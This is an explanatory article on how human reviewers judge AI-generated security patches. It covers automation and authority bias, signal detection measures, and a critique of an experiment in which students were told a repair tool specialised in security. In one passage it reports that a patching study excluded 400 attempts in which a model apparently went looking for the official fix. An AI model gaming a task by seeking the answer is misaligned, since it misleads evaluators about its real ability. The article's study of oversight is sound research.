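# Automation bias in human review of AI-generated code fixes, and the effect of labelling a patch as the work of a specialised tool

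## How a person reviews a code fix written by a machine

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change before it becomes part of a program. The change, called a patch, adds, removes or alters lines of source code, here to fix a bug or a security flaw. Projects usually receive patches as pull requests, which combine the patch with a written description. Reviewers discuss the pull request and then merge it into the project or reject it.

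For most of the history of programming, people wrote patches, and reviewers often knew the author. Since about 2009 researchers have been building software that writes patches, a field called automated program repair, and language models have since turned it into a commercial product. A person usually still decides whether to accept a patch. According to its help page, OpenAI's *Codex Security* looks for vulnerabilities and proposes patches for human review, but does not change code on its own. The quality of the repaired program therefore depends partly on how well people judge machine-written patches, and on what sways them besides the code. A specialist label, which states that the patch comes from a tool specialised in security, might sway them.

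### One fix, from report to decision

Consider an invented example. A small company's website lets customers download their invoices, and this function fetches the file:

```python
def read_invoice(name):
    path = os.path.realpath("/srv/invoices/" + name)
    return open(path).read()
```

The function joins the requested file name to the invoice folder, works out the full path and returns the file's contents. In a path, two dots mean "go up one folder", so a customer who asks for `../keys/private.txt` receives a file from outside the invoice folder. Security engineers call this flaw path traversal.

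The repair begins with a report, often an alert from a scanner that traces how outside input reaches a risky operation. The reviewer can see which lines the alert concerns and the type of weakness. Sometimes the report also includes a proof of vulnerability, an input that triggers the flaw on demand. Codex Security, for instance, tries to reproduce a suspected flaw in an isolated environment before reporting it.

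Next the tool generates a patch. GitHub's *What is an Application Card?* describes this step for Copilot Autofix, which suggests fixes for scanner alerts. The language model receives the alert, short pieces of code around each location the alert mentions, roughly the first ten lines of every file involved, and the scanner's help text for that kind of flaw. The reviewer sees the proposed change in place in the code, along with a prose explanation. Because the same system produces both, the explanation is not independent evidence that the change is right. GitHub lists among the system's limitations that it "has no understanding of the programmer's intent".

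Automatic checks come next. *PatchIsland* (2026), which describes a system for continuous vulnerability repair, lists three: compiling the patched program, trying to reproduce the vulnerability, and checking that the program still works, usually by running the project's tests. Some tools check and revise a fix repeatedly. According to GitHub's *About autofix for code scanning*, an agent can explore the code, write a fix, run the scanner again and keep revising until it opens a pull request. The reviewer can see that the checks passed, but has to read the tests to find out how much of the program's behaviour they covered.

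Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, summarise earlier research that links a pull request's acceptance to the size of the change, test results, discussion, and the contributor's history and membership of the project. When a machine wrote the patch, the signals about the contributor are less direct, and the tool's name is one of the few remaining facts about the author.

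A reviewer can also run the program, write an extra test or read the neighbouring files, but this takes time. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) cites a figure of 16 minutes of human assessment per patch and calls that too long to spend on every patch a tool generates. *Trust Enhancement Issues in Program Repair* (Noller, Shariffdeen and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2021 survey of 103 software practitioners, in which 72% were willing to review automatically generated patches and 72% would look at no more than five. GitHub justifies its suggestions partly by pointing out that developers often have little training in secure coding, so the reviewer may know little about the kind of flaw being fixed.

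### Why a patch can pass every test and still be wrong

Suppose that the company has three tests. A customer can open `17.txt`, a request for a missing file produces an error, and the function refuses `../keys/private.txt`. Here are three possible patches, each of which adds one check before the function's last line:

```python
# Patch A
if not path.startswith("/srv/invoices"): raise Forbidden

# Patch B
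if "/" in name: raise Forbidden

# Patch C
if not path.startswith("/srv/invoices/"): raise Forbidden
```

All three pass. Patch C is correct, because only files inside the invoice folder have a path that begins with that text. Patch B closes the flaw, because nobody can leave the folder without typing a slash, but it also stops customers from opening `2025/17.txt` if the company files some invoices by year. Patch A is wrong. It differs from Patch C only in lacking the final slash, so its check also accepts files in any neighbouring folder whose name starts with the same letters, such as `/srv/invoices-internal`.

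Patch A copies a real mistake. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) traces it in plexus-utils, a library for building Java software. In 2016 the project fixed a path traversal flaw in its code for unpacking archives by checking that each file's path began with the path of the target folder. The fix stopped the reported attack and its deeper variants, but if the target folder was called `target`, a path into a neighbouring folder called `target_EVIL` still passed the check. A second fix added the missing separator more than nine years later. The first fix had correctly identified the weakness and its location, and its only error was in how it checked the folder boundary.

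Researchers call a patch that passes all available tests a plausible patch, whether or not it is correct. A plausible patch can be wrong because tests specify a program's behaviour for only a handful of inputs. Noller and colleagues illustrate this with a function that copies characters from one array to another and crashes when asked to copy more than fit. In each of their three tests the right answer happens to be 3, so a patch that stops copying at three characters passes them all but is wrong for arrays of any other length. Passing the tests but failing on other inputs is usually called overfitting.

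Replaying the original attack can also miss a flawed patch. In the P2Patch system, one AI agent writes a patch and another attacks the patched program. In trials on 101 known vulnerabilities, the attacking agent found a different working exploit in 41% of runs after the patch had blocked the first.

How often plausible patches turn out to be wrong depends heavily on the flaws and the tools. From 2023 to 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA held the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of two reference agents, running on 2025 models, on the competition's 63 flaws, most of them planted. Two experts examined the patches that had passed the build, the replayed attack and the functional tests, and rejected 20 of 53 from Claude Code, a general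 coding agent, and 26 of 57 from a minimal repair agent. Some patches suppressed a symptom, for example by capping the number of rounds in an endless loop without fixing its cause. One patch to an image library stopped a crash but produced wrong colours along the edges. Another patch removed a line that released memory, which caused a memory leak.

A larger test produced worse results, under harsher conditions. In 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), two models that were current in mid-2026 wrote 6,480 patches for six recently disclosed flaws. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model appeared to have gone looking for the official fix, and sorted the other 6,080 by result:

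| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Closed the flaw and kept the program's behaviour | 26.0% |
| Closed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The researchers picked flaws whose proper fixes were complicated, and some of their prompts deliberately contained false information about the cause, so these rates don't describe ordinary pull requests. The share of clean fixes rose to 31% with vetted information and fell to 15% with wrong information. The grading is also open to question. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet explain in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* that the two models graded the patches, including their own, and people looked at the cases where the models disagreed. The table does show that the middle category, represented above by Patch B, is far from rare.

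Security patches were unreliable even before language models began writing them. *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025) cites an earlier count by Li and colleagues, in which about 12% of security patches were defective: 7% did not fully fix the flaw and 5% introduced a new one. Nobody matched those patches with the machine-written ones for difficulty, so the defect rates cannot be compared directly.

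### What "specialised" can mean

The first repair tools searched for patches. GenProg, the best known, makes small random edits to a faulty program, keeps the versions that pass more tests, and continues until one passes them all. Other tools apply templates, which are ready-made edits for familiar mistakes such as a missing check for an empty value. ExtractFix, a tool for fixing vulnerabilities, instead uses templates to derive a condition that rules out the crash, for instance that a position must lie within both arrays, and then looks for a patch that satisfies it. Noller and colleagues point out that this guarantees the overflow is gone, but the function may still do its job wrongly.

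A newer, more general method uses a language model, which writes the patch as text from the code and a description of the problem. Coding agents can also search a whole project, run programs and try again after an error. All seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge built their patching around language models.

Calling a tool of this kind "specialised in security" can mean several things, including that its developers built it for security work. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that combines a language model with a debugger, several kinds of program analysis, and fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs to trigger failures. A second model compares the old code with the new. When Popa and Flynn wrote, open-source projects had accepted 72 of its fixes, and human researchers were checking every patch before submission. Infosecurity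 Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* reports that the research project has since become a commercial service.

The word can also describe training data. SeqTrans, a research tool for Java, learned its edits from past vulnerability fixes.

In other products, a specialised security tool finds the flaw and a separate coding tool writes the patch. GitHub offers Autofix as a security feature, but GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, writes the fixes, and the security knowledge comes largely from the scanner that supplies the alert. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes a similar workflow, in which a security agent finds and validates the flaw and the coding agent Codex then writes the patch. The label "from a security tool" would be fair for either patch, but a reviewer would learn little from it about what wrote the code. In the most extreme case, a vendor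 can label a general-purpose tool as a security tool without changing it.

Even real specialisation is a weak predictor of accuracy. Every finalist in the AI Cyber Challenge had built its system to find and repair vulnerabilities, but Zhang and colleagues report that the share of valid patches among those submitted ranged from 23.3% for one team to 100% for another. They also report that the two weakest teams' failures were concentrated on one or two challenges.

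### Automation bias and its neighbours

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. The definition comes from Mosier and colleagues, who say people use the machine's cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software). This bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice, as when a reviewer merges Patch A because the tool proposed it. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the same reviewer overlooks a second traversal flaw further down the file because the scanner raised no alert there.

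Complacency is a failure of monitoring. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* lists three conditions that most definitions share: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than they should, and performs badly as a result. A reviewer who glances at the fortieth patch of the day and clicks "merge" is complacent. One who reads Patch A closely, wonders about the missing slash and then decides that the tool must be right shows automation bias without complacency. In less clear cases, the two are hard to separate. Researchers count omission and commission errors under both headings. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes automation bias in doctors as accepting the system's guidance and no longer looking for confirming evidence, which to an observer would look much like too little monitoring.

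Authority bias is the tendency to give a claim extra weight because of its source's standing, beyond what that standing shows about accuracy. It can favour a human-written patch from a famous engineer, or a patch from a tool labelled as a specialist, which the reviewer receives as both automated and expert advice. Comparing a labelled machine patch with an unlabelled one isolates the effect of presenting the advice as expert, because a machine wrote both.

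People also rely on automation too little. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 distinction between misuse of automation, which includes relying on it too much, and disuse, which means neglecting it where it would help. Disuse is common, and according to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect system is, perhaps because they expect machines to be flawless. In code review, disuse means rejecting Patch C because a machine wrote it, which leaves the private keys exposed until someone produces another fix. A reviewer who becomes more suspicious of every patch will reject more good patches like C as well as more bad ones like A.

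To judge the effect of a specialist label, we therefore need to know which patches reviewers accept more often, as well as whether they accept more overall. The label would be useful if it raised acceptance only for correct patches. If acceptance rose as much for Patch A as for Patch C, reviewers would be responding to the name regardless of whether the fix was right. One experiment tested this directly by falsely telling some reviewers that a general-purpose repair tool had been designed for security.

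## When a label should change the decision, and how bias is measured

A reviewer can accept more patches after learning that a security tool wrote them without being biased. If security tools write correct patches more often, the label is evidence, and a reviewer who ignored it would make worse decisions. Whether the label had too much influence depends on how accurate the tool is, how much the reviewer learned from the code, and how serious each kind of mistake is.

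### How much a true label is worth

Bayes' rule describes how a belief should change with new evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that a patch is correct divided by the chance that it is wrong:

```
odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio   = share of correct patches that the reading approves
                     / share of wrong patches that the reading approves
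```

The label affects the odds before reading, and the likelihood ratio measures how much the reviewer learns from the code.

In an invented example, a generic tool's patches are correct 30% of the time and a specialised tool's 60% of the time. From reading the code alone, a reviewer would approve 80% of correct patches and 40% of wrong ones, whichever tool wrote them. That is a likelihood ratio of 2, so approval doubles the odds that a patch is correct, from 0.43 to 0.86 for the generic tool and from 1.5 to 3 for the specialised one. Out of 100 generic patches, the reviewer would approve 24 correct and 28 wrong ones, so an approved patch has a 46% chance of being correct. Out of 100 specialised patches, the reviewer would approve 48 correct and 16 wrong ones, which raises the chance to 75%.

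Whether 0.46 or 0.75 is good enough depends on the costs. Call the cost of merging a wrong patch C_wrong and the cost of refusing a correct one C_missed. If a patch is correct with probability p, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_wrong, and refusing it has an expected cost of p × C_missed. Accepting is cheaper when

```
p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_missed)
```

This is the acceptance threshold, which is 0.70 for losses of 7 and 3. At that threshold, a true label should change the decision, with the reviewer refusing an approved patch from the generic tool but accepting an equally good-looking one from the specialised tool.

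Now suppose the generic tool carries the specialist label. A reviewer who believes the label will put the chance that a patch is correct at 0.75 and accept it, although the real chance is 0.46. Over 100 patches, accepting every patch that passes the reviewer's reading produces a loss of 214 units, compared with 90 for refusing them all. If the label were true, the same policy would produce a loss of 148 units, compared with 180 for refusing them all.

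The deceived reviewer reasoned correctly, so an experiment can show that a false label does harm without showing authority bias, the tendency to give a source more weight than its accuracy supports. In the example, the reviewer is justified in letting the true label multiply the odds by 3.5. If the specialised tool were right only 40% of the time, an approved patch would be correct with probability 0.57, and accepting it because of the label would be a mistake, even though the label was true and the tool was the better of the two. An experimenter could separate deception from bias by asking reviewers how often they expect the tool to be right, before and after they see the label.

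Often a label should not change the decision. In the example, it matters only when the threshold is between 0.46 and 0.75. If a wrong merge is nine times as bad as a missed fix, the threshold is 0.90 and the reviewer should refuse both patches. More accurate reading can also make the label unnecessary. If a reviewer's reading approves 95% of correct patches and 5% of wrong ones, an approved patch has a 0.89 probability of being correct if it came from the generic tool and 0.97 if it came from the specialised one. The reviewer should then accept both at any threshold below 0.89.

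The calculation assumes that wrong patches from both tools are equally easy to spot, which may not hold in practice. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which analyses what practitioners write about reviewing, reports the view that polished AI code gets less attention. If the specialised tool's mistakes were polished enough that 60% of them passed the reviewer's reading, a patch that passed would be correct with probability 0.67, and the reviewer should refuse it even though the label is true.

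Reviewers also have to judge whether the label is honest. In the example, the reviewer would have to be about 80% sure that the label was true before accepting the patch. *The appeal to expert opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2016) models arguments from authority with a network of probabilities that treats an expert's expertise and trustworthiness separately. People seem able to combine such information roughly correctly. In experiments by Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), the content of an argument and its source combined by multiplication, as Bayes' rule predicts.

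### Sensitivity and the response criterion

Signal detection theory can describe how real reviewers decide which patches to accept. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who check the outputs of AI systems. The theory assumes that each patch gives the reviewer an impression of how good it is. Correct patches look better on average, but some incorrect patches look better than some correct ones. The reviewer accepts every patch that looks better than some cut-off, called the criterion.

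Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas. Let H be the share of correct patches that the reviewer accepts and F the share of wrong patches that the reviewer accepts:

```
sensitivity   d′ = z(H) − z(F)
criterion     c  = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]
```

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell correct patches from wrong ones, and higher values mean better discrimination. A c of 0 is neutral, and a negative c means the reviewer leans towards accepting. Some studies reverse the sign. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models as overseers, counts rejecting a flawed answer as a "hit", so a negative c there means the model leans towards rejecting.

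The acceptance threshold is how probable it must be that a patch is correct, such as 0.70, before a reviewer accepts it. The criterion is how good the code has to look for the reviewer to reach that probability. A reviewer who expects a tool's patches to be correct more often reaches 0.70 on weaker evidence from the code, so the criterion falls even though the threshold stays the same.

The table shows two possible effects of a label on the reviewer in the example. The last column assumes half the patches are correct.

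| | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches accepted | d′ | c | All patches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 | 60% |
| Label lowers the criterion only | 91% | 60% | 1.09 | −0.80 | 75.5% |
| Label reduces inspection | 72% | 51% | 0.56 | −0.30 | 61.5% |

In the second row, the reviewer examines the code as carefully as before but sets a lower bar for accepting it. They therefore accept more patches that they would have narrowly refused, both correct and wrong. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the consequences of each kind of error and on how reliable the tool is. In the third row, the reviewer skims the code, assuming the specialised tool is reliable. This makes it harder to tell correct patches from wrong ones, so the reviewer accepts more wrong patches and refuses more correct ones.

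The right remedy depends on whether reviewers miss faults because their criterion has changed or because their sensitivity has fallen. Stanislaw and Todorov describe quality-control inspectors who find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in criterion rather than a loss of sensitivity from fatigue, and the remedies researchers devised for it would fail if sensitivity were the cause. In code review, a warning against trusting labels might correct a criterion that is too low, but it would do little for a reviewer who has stopped reading closely unless it also made them return to the code.

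A lower criterion does not prove bias either. With losses of 7 and 3 and a d′ of 1.09, the criterion that minimises expected loss is about 1.55 for the generic tool and 0.40 for the specialised one, so an ideal reviewer would lower the criterion a great deal on learning that the tool was specialised. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) similarly concludes that, for advice in general, leaning towards acceptance improves performance when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt it when the AI is less accurate.

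*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports such a shift in an experiment with word puzzles. The 290 participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, either alone or with help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Three designs that included a recommendation lowered the criterion, c, by between 0.19 and 0.34 compared with working alone. A fourth design, which let people explore the evidence without a recommendation, had no significant effect on c. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity (d′) differed significantly between the groups. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge did not affect the criterion. Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias. That is debatable, because people without recommendations were very reluctant to report a theme, and the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. Whether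 the shift is a bias depends on how serious each kind of error is, and for word puzzles there is no obvious way to decide that.

According to Stanislaw and Todorov, d′ is independent of the criterion only if a reviewer's impressions of correct and wrong patches both follow bell curves of equal width, and accept-or-refuse decisions alone cannot test this. Researchers can test it by asking for graded answers, such as how sure the reviewer is that a patch is correct. When an experiment has few patches, a reviewer may also accept every correct one, which makes H 100% and z infinite. One common correction adds half an acceptance and one patch, so four out of four becomes 4.5 out of five.

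### What the simpler measures miss

Most studies of reviewers report simpler measures than d′ and c. The overall acceptance rate is the easiest to collect, but it can mislead. In the table, it rises by 15.5 points when only the criterion changes, and hardly changes when sensitivity falls by half.

Splitting decisions by whether the patch was correct is a large improvement. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), an experiment with 385 participants, calls accepting an incorrect change over-compliance and rejecting a correct one under-compliance. Over-compliance as a share of incorrect patches is F, and under-compliance as a share of correct patches is 1 − H, so the two together are enough to calculate d′ and c. Over-compliance alone is not enough to distinguish the second row of the table from the third.

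Even the pair of rates depends on results that reviewers could not foresee. In the example, a quarter of the specialised patches that pass the reading are wrong, but accepting them is still the right policy. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They also calculate how well a second ideal decision-maker would do if it had to follow the AI as often as the people did but could choose the best occasions. The gap in performance between the two ideals is the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely, and the gap between the second ideal and the people is the loss from following it on the wrong occasions.

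Guo and colleagues applied this method to an earlier experiment with questions from a law school admission test. They found that participants had followed the AI more often than the ideal, but that this had lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a remedy that only made people more sceptical would not have fixed the main problem. The method can be applied to code review, but it needs some changes because it compares the AI's answer with the person's own, and a reviewer usually has no patch of their own.

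In some experiments, reviewers first decide without the label, then learn which tool wrote each patch and may change their decision. Comparing each reviewer's two decisions removes the effect of differences in skill and strictness between reviewers. But reviewers may also switch because they had a second look or because the experimenter seemed to expect it, so the design needs a group that gets a second look without new information. The count of switches also has to allow for reviewers who had already chosen the labelled patch and so could not switch to it. A switch from a wrong patch to a correct one is an improvement, regardless of what prompted it.

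Trust ratings measure an attitude, which may not affect decisions. They are also hard to interpret without knowing the tool's accuracy, because the same high trust can suit one tool and be far too high for another. Telling people the accuracy also seems to help them more than explaining the tool's answer. In Guo and colleagues' analysis of a study on spotting fake hotel reviews, participants who saw the AI's accuracy were better at judging when to follow it than those who saw its answer with the influential words highlighted. However, the AI was so much better at the task than the participants that nearly every group would have scored higher by always following it.

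Reading time is hard to interpret as a measure of inspection. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who received a bare recommendation took 28.9 seconds per puzzle and those who explored the evidence without one took 48.5, with no significant difference in accuracy. The practitioners in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* describe sceptics who are slow because they check more, and others who are slow because nobody can explain why the code looks as it does. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) examined whether long reviews or repeated rounds of revision were associated with the survival of inefficient AI-written code, and concluded that these measures do not adequately capture the effort of judging such code.

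### When a study finds no difference

Suppose 100 reviewers see a patch with a security label and 60 accept it, while another 100 see it without the label and 52 accept it. The difference of 8 points is not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to +22 points, so the label may have reduced acceptance slightly or raised it by as much as 22 points. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains that a non-significant result shows only that the data would be unsurprising if there were no effect. The study may have been too small to detect one. He found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them relied on a non-significant result.

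In an equivalence test, the researcher assumes there is a meaningful difference unless the data rule it out. The researcher first decides what difference would be large enough to matter, say 10 points either way, and then runs two one-sided tests. One checks whether the data rule out a true difference of −10 or lower, and the other checks the same for +10 or higher. If the data rule out both, the researcher can treat the groups as equivalent for practical purposes. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the two bounds. In the example, the interval runs from about −4 to +20, so the study has shown neither a difference nor equivalence. With 2,000 reviewers in each group and acceptance rates of 52% and 50%, the interval would run from about −1 to +5, and the researcher could rule out an effect of 10 points or more in either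 direction.

Testing for equivalence within narrower bounds requires a larger sample. Even if the true difference is zero, Lakens calculates that a study comparing two averages needs 70 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a difference of 0.5 standard deviations, 191 for 0.3 and 1,713 for 0.1. The result therefore depends heavily on the bounds, and Lakens recommends fixing them in advance. Drug regulators, for example, often treat differences of up to 20% as clinically irrelevant. A failed equivalence test does not prove that the groups differ.

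An equivalence result also applies only to the quantity tested. In the table above, the reviewer who inspects less accepts 61.5% of all patches, compared with 60% without a label. With enough data and bounds of 10 points, a researcher testing acceptance rates would conclude that the label made no practical difference, even though that reviewer's sensitivity had fallen by half.

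## The experiment that told reviewers a patch came from a security tool

In *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches* (2024), Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci had 72 master's students judge machine-written fixes for real vulnerabilities. The researchers then told the students that one of the repair tools specialised in security, which was true for one group and false for the other. After the announcement, more students chose the labelled patches, and some gave up a correct patch for a wrong one. The researchers think authority bias is the most likely reason. The label probably did influence the students, but the design doesn't rule out other explanations, including that they reasoned sensibly from what they had been told.

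### Seven flaws and 34 patches

The flaws come from Vul4J, a collection of 79 real vulnerabilities in open-source Java projects. The researchers ran seven repair tools on all 79. Six of the tools were generic (ARJA, RSRepair-A, Cardumen, jGenProg, jKali and TBar), and the seventh, SeqTrans, was the security tool. They produced patches that passed the tests for only 14 vulnerabilities, and the researchers picked seven of these, covering several kinds of weakness.

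The researchers took the right answers from *APR4Vul* (Bui, Paramitha and colleagues, 2024), in which three experts had compared each patch with the developers' own fix. A correct patch closes the flaw and keeps the program working as before. A partially correct one closes the flaw but may break something else, like Patch B in the invoice example. A wrong one does no more than pass the tests. The experts agreed about 75% of the time before they settled their differences by discussion, so a few of the right answers are debatable.

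The table lists the patches for each flaw and how many students chose SeqTrans's patch before they heard of any label.

| Flaw | Correct / partially correct / wrong patches | SeqTrans's patch | Students who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting, JavaMelody | 1 / 3 / 0 | correct | 45 |
| Path traversal, Spring Framework | 0 / 0 / 5 | wrong | 22 |
| Information disclosure, Cloud Foundry UAA | 2 / 1 / 2 | wrong | 5 |
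| Infinite loop, Commons Compress | 3 / 0 / 2 | wrong | 20 |
| Infinite loop, Commons Imaging | 0 / 4 / 1 | wrong | 45 |
| Infinite loop, Jenkins | 0 / 0 / 5 | wrong | 28 |
| Unsafe deserialisation, XStream | 1 / 2 / 2 | wrong | 20 |

Eighty students took part for a small bonus mark in a course on security experiments that the researchers taught. The researchers excluded those who refused consent or spent less than 15 minutes on the instruction videos. Most of the remaining students had used Java in university projects, but 58% had no experience of finding vulnerabilities. They had a 90-minute training session on vulnerabilities and, a week later, an introduction to repair tools. Afterwards, 67% agreed at least somewhat that they had understood the task, and 11% disagreed.

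The experiment ran in a three-hour lab session, with the two groups in separate rooms. An add-on to the code editor highlighted the faulty line and showed the four or five competing patches. Students rated each patch as correct, partially correct or wrong, and picked one to adopt. In this first phase, the researchers presented every tool as generic. In the second phase, they told one group that SeqTrans was a security tool and gave the other group the same kind of information about a generic tool. All the students could then review and change their answers.

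### Most verdicts were "wrong"

Papotti and colleagues report that the students correctly identified 43% of wrong patches and 24% of correct patches, and called 11% of wrong patches correct. They conclude that wrong patches are easier to identify and that code review might therefore work well as a filter.

Their table of individual verdicts reproduces the 24% and the 11%, as averages over the flaws. It does not reproduce the 43%. The same method gives 64%, and pooling all the verdicts gives 67%. (The table also contains 73 verdicts per patch, one more than the number of participants.) The pooled figures are:

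| The patch was | Called wrong | Called partially correct | Called correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (17 patches) | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| Partially correct (10 patches) | 75% | 18% | 7% |
| Correct (7 patches) | 56% | 22% | 22% |

Students most often answered "wrong" for every kind of patch. A student who called every patch wrong without reading it would identify all the wrong patches and none of the correct ones, which would seem to support the claim that wrong patches are easier to spot. The students were not that careless, but the comparison cannot distinguish skill at finding faults from a readiness to say "wrong".

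Signal detection analysis measures the students' ability to tell correct patches from wrong ones separately from their tendency to refuse patches. If "correct" counts as accepting a patch and the other two verdicts count as refusing it, the students accepted 24% of correct patches and 11% of wrong ones. Their sensitivity (d′) was therefore about 0.5, which is poor, and their criterion was about +1, which is a strong lean towards refusing. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, they would have accepted 60% of the correct patches and refused 60% of the wrong ones, and neither kind would have looked easier to recognise. The estimate of d′ is rough because it pools different people and rests on only seven correct patches. It falls to 0.3 if "partially correct" also counts as accepting.

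The researchers' pilot supports this reading. Sixteen students gave usable answers about the six generic tools' patches for the same seven flaws. They called 44% of correct patches correct and 41% of wrong patches wrong, so the asymmetry was absent. Their sensitivity was about 0.6, close to that of the later students, but they were much less inclined to reject patches.

The students' tendency to answer "wrong" was reasonable, since only 7 of the 34 patches were correct. But they called more than half of the correct patches wrong, and only 39% of their "correct" verdicts were right.

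Papotti and colleagues also expected students to mistake partially correct patches for correct ones, but students made that mistake with only 7% of the partially correct patches. They didn't recognise these patches as partially correct either, and gave that verdict slightly less often to them than to the other patches.

### What changed after the announcement

The main test compares how often students adopted the labelled patches before and after the announcement. Adoption rose (t = −13.27, p = 5.65 × 10⁻⁶); t is negative because the earlier figure was smaller.

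The label test almost certainly used the seven flaws as its units, not the 72 students. A given t value produces a smaller p-value when there are more independent units, so the p-value indicates the number of units. With seven paired differences, one for each flaw, the test's t value gives a one-sided p of 5.65 × 10⁻⁶, which is the printed figure. With 72 students as the units, p would be below 10⁻¹⁸. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers did compare students, and reported a p of 2.39 × 10⁻²⁴ for a t of 15.12.

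That matters because the same students contributed to all seven counts. If twenty students switched to the labelled patch on every flaw and nobody else switched, the seven increases would be nearly identical and t would be very large, although only twenty people had responded to the label. The result leaves little doubt that adoption rose among these students on these flaws, but the p-value is a poor guide to what another class would do. An analysis that allowed for differences between people as well as between flaws would be better, and it is still possible because the students' answers are in the public dataset for *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches* (2024).

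The paper's diagram of the switches shows that, in the group with the true label, 36 went from one wrong patch to another and 17 from a correct patch to a wrong one. Papotti and colleagues describe the 36 as participants, but the numbers almost certainly count switches, because each student made seven choices and 36 people would be the whole group if the researchers had split the class evenly. With an even split, the group made about 250 choices, and the 53 switches are about a fifth of them, which is a large response to one sentence about a tool.

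The researchers had predicted that the true and false labels would cause the same amount of switching, which would suggest that students were responding to the words and not to something about the patches. They ran an equivalence test that counted the two groups' rates as equivalent if neither exceeded the other by more than a quarter. The test ruled out a difference that large in one direction (p = 0.01) but not in the other (p = 0.37), so the researchers could not show equivalence. Students with the false label switched more often, so presumably the test could not rule out that the false label had a much stronger effect.

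Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because the two labels were attached to different patches. Before students knew where the patches came from, they chose SeqTrans's in 185 of 511 cases, or 36%, compared with the 21% expected from random picks. The researchers allowed for this by counting switches as a share of those still possible. But the students who could still switch to SeqTrans's patch had already passed it over, and the other group may have had more persuadable students left.

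### Other reasons to switch

Papotti and colleagues considered whether students had instead used the second phase to think again and find a better patch. They rejected this explanation because so many switches brought no improvement or made things worse, and concluded that authority bias was the most likely explanation. In their closing discussion, they wrote more cautiously that there might be such a bias.

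The lack of improvement is weak evidence, because improvement was hardly possible. SeqTrans's patch was correct for one flaw out of seven. Before the announcement, 326 of the 511 choices across both groups were for some other patch. If every one of those students had followed a true label, the results would have been:

| Switch | Number of choices |
|---|---|
| Wrong to wrong | 141 |
| Correct to wrong | 104 |
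| Partially correct to wrong | 53 |
| Partially correct to correct | 28 |

Only the last row is an improvement, and all 28 choices in it concern the JavaMelody flaw. For two other flaws, in Spring and Jenkins, every available patch was wrong, so even a student who reconsidered carefully could only switch from one wrong patch to another. This set of patches would therefore produce many useless switches, whatever the students' reasons were.

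The same problem affects the claim that the label worked "irrespective of correctness". Testing that claim requires reasonable numbers of both correct and wrong labelled patches, but only one correct patch and six wrong ones carried the true label.

Correctness may have mattered a little. Students switched from one wrong patch to another 36 times, where the class as a whole had 141 opportunities, and from a correct patch to a wrong one 17 times, where it had 104. If the true-label group made the same mix of first choices as the whole class, students who first chose a wrong patch were about one and a half times as likely to switch as those who first chose a correct one. This comparison is rough because the choices also differed in which flaw they concerned.

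No group revised its answers without new information, so the effect of reconsidering alone is unknown. It probably does not explain the whole result, because people who reconsider without new information should switch to the labelled patches about as often as they switch away from them.

The students also had a reason to think that the researchers wanted them to switch. The researchers taught their course, gave them one new fact and invited them to change their answers. That fact was the only new information since the first phase, so a student who changed nothing would have been ignoring it.

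The requirement to adopt a patch probably matters more. Students had to pick one for every flaw, even when they thought all of them were bad. They made 511 choices but called a patch correct only 289 times, so in at least 222 cases (43%) they adopted a patch they had not called correct. Someone who dislikes all five patches and then hears that one came from a security tool has a good reason to pick that one. In ordinary code review, the same person could reject all five, and the label might make no difference.

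Following the label made sense only if security tools write better security patches, but the students had no reason to doubt that they do. Papotti and colleagues call it a natural hypothesis that specialised tools perform better. Nobody told the students how often SeqTrans was right, or asked them how often they thought it was. Without data on their expectations, the experiment can't separate authority bias from simple deception.

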